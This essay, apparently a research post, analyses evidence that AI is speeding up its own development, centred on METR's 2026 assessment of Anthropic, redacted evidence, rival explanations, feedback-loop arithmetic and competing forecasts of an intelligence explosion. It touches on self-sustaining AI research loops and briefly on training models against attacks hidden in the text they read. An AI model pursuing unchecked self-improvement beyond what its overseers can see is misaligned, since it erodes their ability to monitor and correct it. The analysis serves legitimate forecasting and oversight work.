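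Better data doesn't always need more people, either. Most of the text collections in the experiment were different selections from the same archive of web pages. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could find better selections by trial and error, training small models on different versions and comparing the scores. AI might speed up this part of progress a lot. But the gains from choosing more carefully among the same pages are limited, so the speedup could be another temporary growth spurt.

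Better algorithms can also let AI systems learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress has had this effect, in which case data need not become a bottleneck. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson argues that much larger gains are possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with vastly less experience than the self-driving car company Waymo needed. He expects automated researchers to find a far more efficient learning method fairly quickly. A system that used it could learn new fields from digital practice and a small amount of human data.

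Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, replies that efficient learning doesn't help if the data doesn't exist. Many of the skills used in AI development, such as managing huge groups of chips or coordinating dozens of research projects, are things people know but haven't written down. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, Reed suspects that it would take months to record enough data and that the first attempt to train on it would fail. He suspects that many such delays would add several years to an intelligence explosion.

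Davidson's example shows that better learning is possible, but not how soon anyone will find a way to achieve it. A teenager also starts driving lessons with some sixteen years of experience of the physical world. Reed's example is stronger for chip making than for software, because an AI laboratory's code and experimental results are already on its computers, which gives its own agents a large record to learn from. But judgement about which project to pursue is harder to record, and it can take months to find out whether a choice was right.

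AI systems can also get data by practising in artificial environments, where software sets a task and scores the attempt. This works very well when the rules are complete. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Mathematics and programming suit this method nearly as well, because a computer can generate many problems, check the answers and keep only the correct ones for training.

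In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* said a shortage of useful environments was the current limit on this kind of training, but expected companies to catch up soon. Companies have since spent heavily on the problem. Transformer reports that their yearly spending on data bought from outside has risen to billions of dollars, though they spend tens of billions on computing power.

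Money hasn't removed the shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that human expertise severely limits how quickly anyone can make them. One of his projects trains models to resist attacks hidden in the text they read. Designing realistic attacks takes specialists, and the supply of good ones is limited. He thinks this could eventually change, but that rushing now produces poor environments.

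McIntyre sells environments, so he benefits somewhat if they are hard to make, but his explanation is plausible. If AI systems learned to build good environments themselves, they could remove much of this delay in fields where software can check the work. This would help less where results take time to appear. As Anthropic points out, greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, though software research rarely requires waits that long.

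## Whether AI progress has sped up so far

METR's assessment of Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed evidence of how much AI already speeds up its own development. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI is probably the main reason. The finding surprised many people who follow the field, including some at METR.

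### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, training compute, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

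METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that such an index uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model can get a score without taking every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It has few links to Epoch AI's public data, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

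To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, puts the recent slope on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. METR's ratio is 1.9, so the earlier slope must have been about 15 points a year.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But Lorica reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. If the analysis includes models from other developers, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR allows for some of this variation, saying it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

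METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of progress rose from 15 to 29 points a year, AI assistance would account for about 11 of the 14 extra points.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People are bad at judging their own productivity, and an engineer who produces 12 times as much doesn't make the whole laboratory 12 times as fast. The increase between the two polls may be more informative than either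 figure, if similar people answered both.

Staff also told METR that AI helps mostly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work contributes less so far. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found: their agents did all the engineering for two research projects but produced papers that experts rejected. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because AECI consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers. A model could improve twice as fast on such tasks while its research judgement improved at the old rate.

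METR found no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data over the next year, so it sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. However, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its present view. The finding also covers only a year. If each generation of models needs more experiments than the last, a laboratory could have enough chips for the next year but too few for the year after.

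### What readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and say whether the findings depended on the removed material.

Most of METR's best evidence has been removed, so readers can see the AECI trend, but not METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration or its analysis of the bottlenecks. These two findings matter most for predicting what happens next. The removed evidence doesn't settle them either, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

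ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR is worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks.

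His second reason is serious, but it means that the more useful AI is for speeding up AI research, the more reason a company has to hide how it does so, and the less outsiders can learn about an intelligence explosion before it happens. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors may like to hear that a company's progress has doubled. METR's independence makes it less likely that the conclusion is merely good publicity, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement much more than they would with an ordinary scientific paper.

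### Public models and other explanations

Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the full title, they also describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

Public models give weaker evidence of a recent acceleration than Anthropic's internal ones. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. The Indian Express reports that METR's data include three of these models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so public scores could lag months behind actual progress.

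dprkay tried several ways of drawing the lines on METR's graph, and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Anthropic's previous best, so a single jump is plausible. This still leaves a faster rate of progress, but it makes the acceleration that could continue smaller than METR's headline figure.

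The best rival explanation comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024. Epoch AI's index for the best public models started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and its slope has been roughly constant since. Most of that change came from OpenAI. The slope for Anthropic's models did not increase until about a year later, in late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. This change also appears in the public index. Nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that the second may have had the same cause as the first, large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic adopting it later.

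METR lists non-AI causes and an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. It still thinks AI explains most of the faster pace today, but the evidence for that is redacted, so we can't tell how well METR's evidence counters nostalgebraist's argument. Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant at the new level if the company is repeating what happened at OpenAI, but should keep rising if the cause is AI assistance that keeps getting better.

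The whole industry can also seem to accelerate when a faster-growing company becomes a bigger part of it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster each year largely because Anthropic's share of it increased. An index of the best models can speed up in the same way when a company that improves faster takes the lead.

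### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's public estimates have risen over the year. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions:

1. Capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
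2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Based on the public version, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She may be right, but that depends partly on the baseline. METR compares the present pace with Anthropic's average between March 2024 and October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was higher than that average, using it as the baseline would give a smaller ratio.

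According to Mowshowitz, the estimate in the system card for a recent Haiku model was about 1.7, and the one in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, was at least 1.5. (A system card is the document in which a company describes a model's tests and risks.)

In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though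 the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

Reasonable methods give values from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific meaning. It matters only because Anthropic's rules attach consequences to the number 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

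Anthropic's evidence from earlier in the year was weaker. In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase would still make researchers more than twice as productive in every standard economic model he tried, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his assumption about the code is a large one, since AI can easily write long code where a person would write something shorter.

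METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how they were framed. Anthropic's first attempts to measure the acceleration were therefore poor, and some of the rise in its estimates since then may come from better measurement.

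### What a self-sustaining loop would require

Seven weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cunningham and colleagues had concluded that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, because each extra ECI point raised research productivity by about 9 per cent and the threshold was 15 per cent. The 9 per cent figure comes from a reported fourfold increase in engineers' productivity as capability rose by 16 points, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold increase over the same 16 points.

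Staff have now reported a twelvefold gain. Whether the answer has changed depends on how far capability rose in the meantime, and the AECI points in METR's report aren't the same as the ECI points in this calculation.

| Reported gain in productivity | Rise in capability | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 16 points | 9% |
| 12-fold | 16 points | 17% |
| 12-fold | 18 points | 15% |
| 12-fold | 29 points | 9% |

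Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the productivity gain per point of capability has increased lately, so an average since the launch of coding agents could be too low for the newest models. Reported productivity doubled between the poll about Mythos 5 and the latest one. If capability rose by no more than five points in that time, the gain was at least about 15 per cent per point. At 29 points a year, a five-point rise takes about two months, so the most recent step may have been near the threshold.

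Apart from the unreliability of self-reports, there is good reason to discount all these figures because they measure how much work people get done, while research also needs experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one, twelve times the labour produces only about 3.5 times the research. Over 16 points, that is about 8 per cent per point instead of 17.

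### How a weak loop can double the pace

METR's finding is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, because a feedback loop well below the threshold for self-sustaining progress can still double the rate of progress.

Suppose an AI company's new staff and chips alone would raise capability by 15 points a year, and each point of progress improves research enough to produce another half point. The first 15 points lead to a further 7.5, those lead to 3.75, and so on, for a total approaching 30 points a year. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without this feedback, but it doesn't keep accelerating, because each round of extra gains is half the size of the one before. If the company stopped hiring people and buying chips, progress would slow down.

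If each gain leads to a further gain k times as large, and k is less than one, the loop eventually multiplies the rate of progress by 1/(1 − k). Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a k of about 0.6, which would make progress two and a half times as fast as it would be with staff and chips alone. So the acceleration METR found is about the size their model predicts for a loop that is not self-sustaining.

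The doubling could also be a temporary burst of the kind that Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts. A year of data is not enough to distinguish such a burst from a loop that has permanently raised the pace, or from one that will raise it further.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam (2026), a technology writer known for his early forecasts of cheap solar power, gives a far lower estimate of the loop's strength in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He argued in September that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, but not explosively. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

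Naam refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but his gap is much wider than theirs, since a k of 0.6 would have to rise by only about two-thirds. His figure implies a k of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster than without the loop. If METR is right about both the size of Anthropic's acceleration and AI's share of it, AI has raised the company's pace from about 18 points a year to 29. A steady loop would need a k of about 0.4 to produce that increase. This estimate is rough, and the recent gains could be a temporary burst, but it suggests that Naam's figure was too pessimistic for Anthropic.

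Naam's better evidence comes from real research work. OpenAI has released data on how often its AI systems complete tasks that its own researchers give them, and Google has released similar data for a single period. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, written in November, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give a task length 33 times OpenAI's figure.

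Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. If AI improved as quickly on real tasks as on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would put real tasks only about five doublings behind. Naam's more important claim is therefore that, between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's systems could reliably complete grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts.

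This is the best public evidence against rapid acceleration, because it comes from the kind of work that would have to speed up. But researchers probably give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it gets better, which would hold down its success rate even if it were improving quickly. The data also measure what AI can finish alone, while Anthropic's staff say most of their gain comes from working with it. An engineer who hands over dozens of ten-minute tasks a day could become much more productive without AI ever completing a long one. It is also quite possible that Anthropic sped up in 2026 while OpenAI did not.

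Naam accepts that METR found an acceleration, but points out that Anthropic had been catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data.

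### Cotra's case for rapid compounding

Cotra starts from METR's conclusion and works backwards to how much AI must be helping researchers:

1. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If only software has sped up, it must have sped up by more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Cotra's range is two- to threefold.
2. Better software takes experimental compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, or about four- to ninefold.
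3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months of it, AI has to contribute still more just to maintain the new pace, so the figure today may be about tenfold.

The result is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report. Their agreement supports both numbers somewhat, but each is very uncertain, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. She compares a tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times the staff.

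She then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. Faster researchers produce better AI, which makes them faster still, and on a naive extrapolation this leads to superintelligence within a year. Her figures for the present, however, also show how much AI's help would have to grow. Suppose that software and training compute each supplied half of past progress, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If L is the number of times AI has multiplied research labour, then

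pace relative to the past = ½ + ½ × √L

A ninefold gain in labour doubles the pace of progress. To double it again, the gain has to reach 49-fold, so AI has to become more than five times as helpful as it is now, and more helpful still because ideas are getting harder to find. This is possible. A 49-fold gain would be about ten months away if AI's contribution doubled every four months, but it could take years or never happen if each doubling took longer than the last.

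Cotra and Naam both accept that ideas get harder to find and that better AI may be necessary just to keep up the present pace. Cotra's extrapolation assumes that each improvement in AI will raise researchers' productivity enough to more than make up for the growing difficulty. Naam, judging by what AI can do in real research, thinks the gain is far too small. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, they disagree about the elasticity of research effort to capability and whether it will keep rising. METR's 1.9 is an estimate of how fast capability has grown, which is compatible with a wide range of values for that elasticity.

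### Measurements that would help

A laboratory could show that the acceleration sustains itself only if its pace kept rising over several generations of models, after subtracting the effect of new staff and chips. Anthropic's pace has risen from about 15 AECI points a year to 29. If it stays near 29 next year, nostalgebraist's explanation and a loop below the threshold will both seem more plausible than Cotra's extrapolation. If it reaches 45, compounding will become much more plausible, unless the company has also begun to expand its staff and experimental compute much faster than before.

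Cunningham and colleagues would most like AI companies to publish three things: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories; how they divide research spending among people, data, experimental compute and running AI researchers; and a direct measure of what AI contributes, such as the share of technical advances it produces. Anthropic gave METR records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on agents and autonomous research, so it already collects much of this. Other laboratories could give outside evaluators the same access, which would show whether the acceleration is limited to Anthropic.

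None of these figures would directly measure how much more research a better model makes possible, because models, staff and chips all improve together. A randomised trial that gave some teams the newest model and others the previous one would come closer, especially if the laboratory repeated it with each new release and kept team size and experimental compute the same. If the newest model scored four ECI points higher, the teams using it would have to do about 75 per cent more research to meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. The laboratory would also need to judge the results on problems without an automatic score, since METR's evidence is weakest there.
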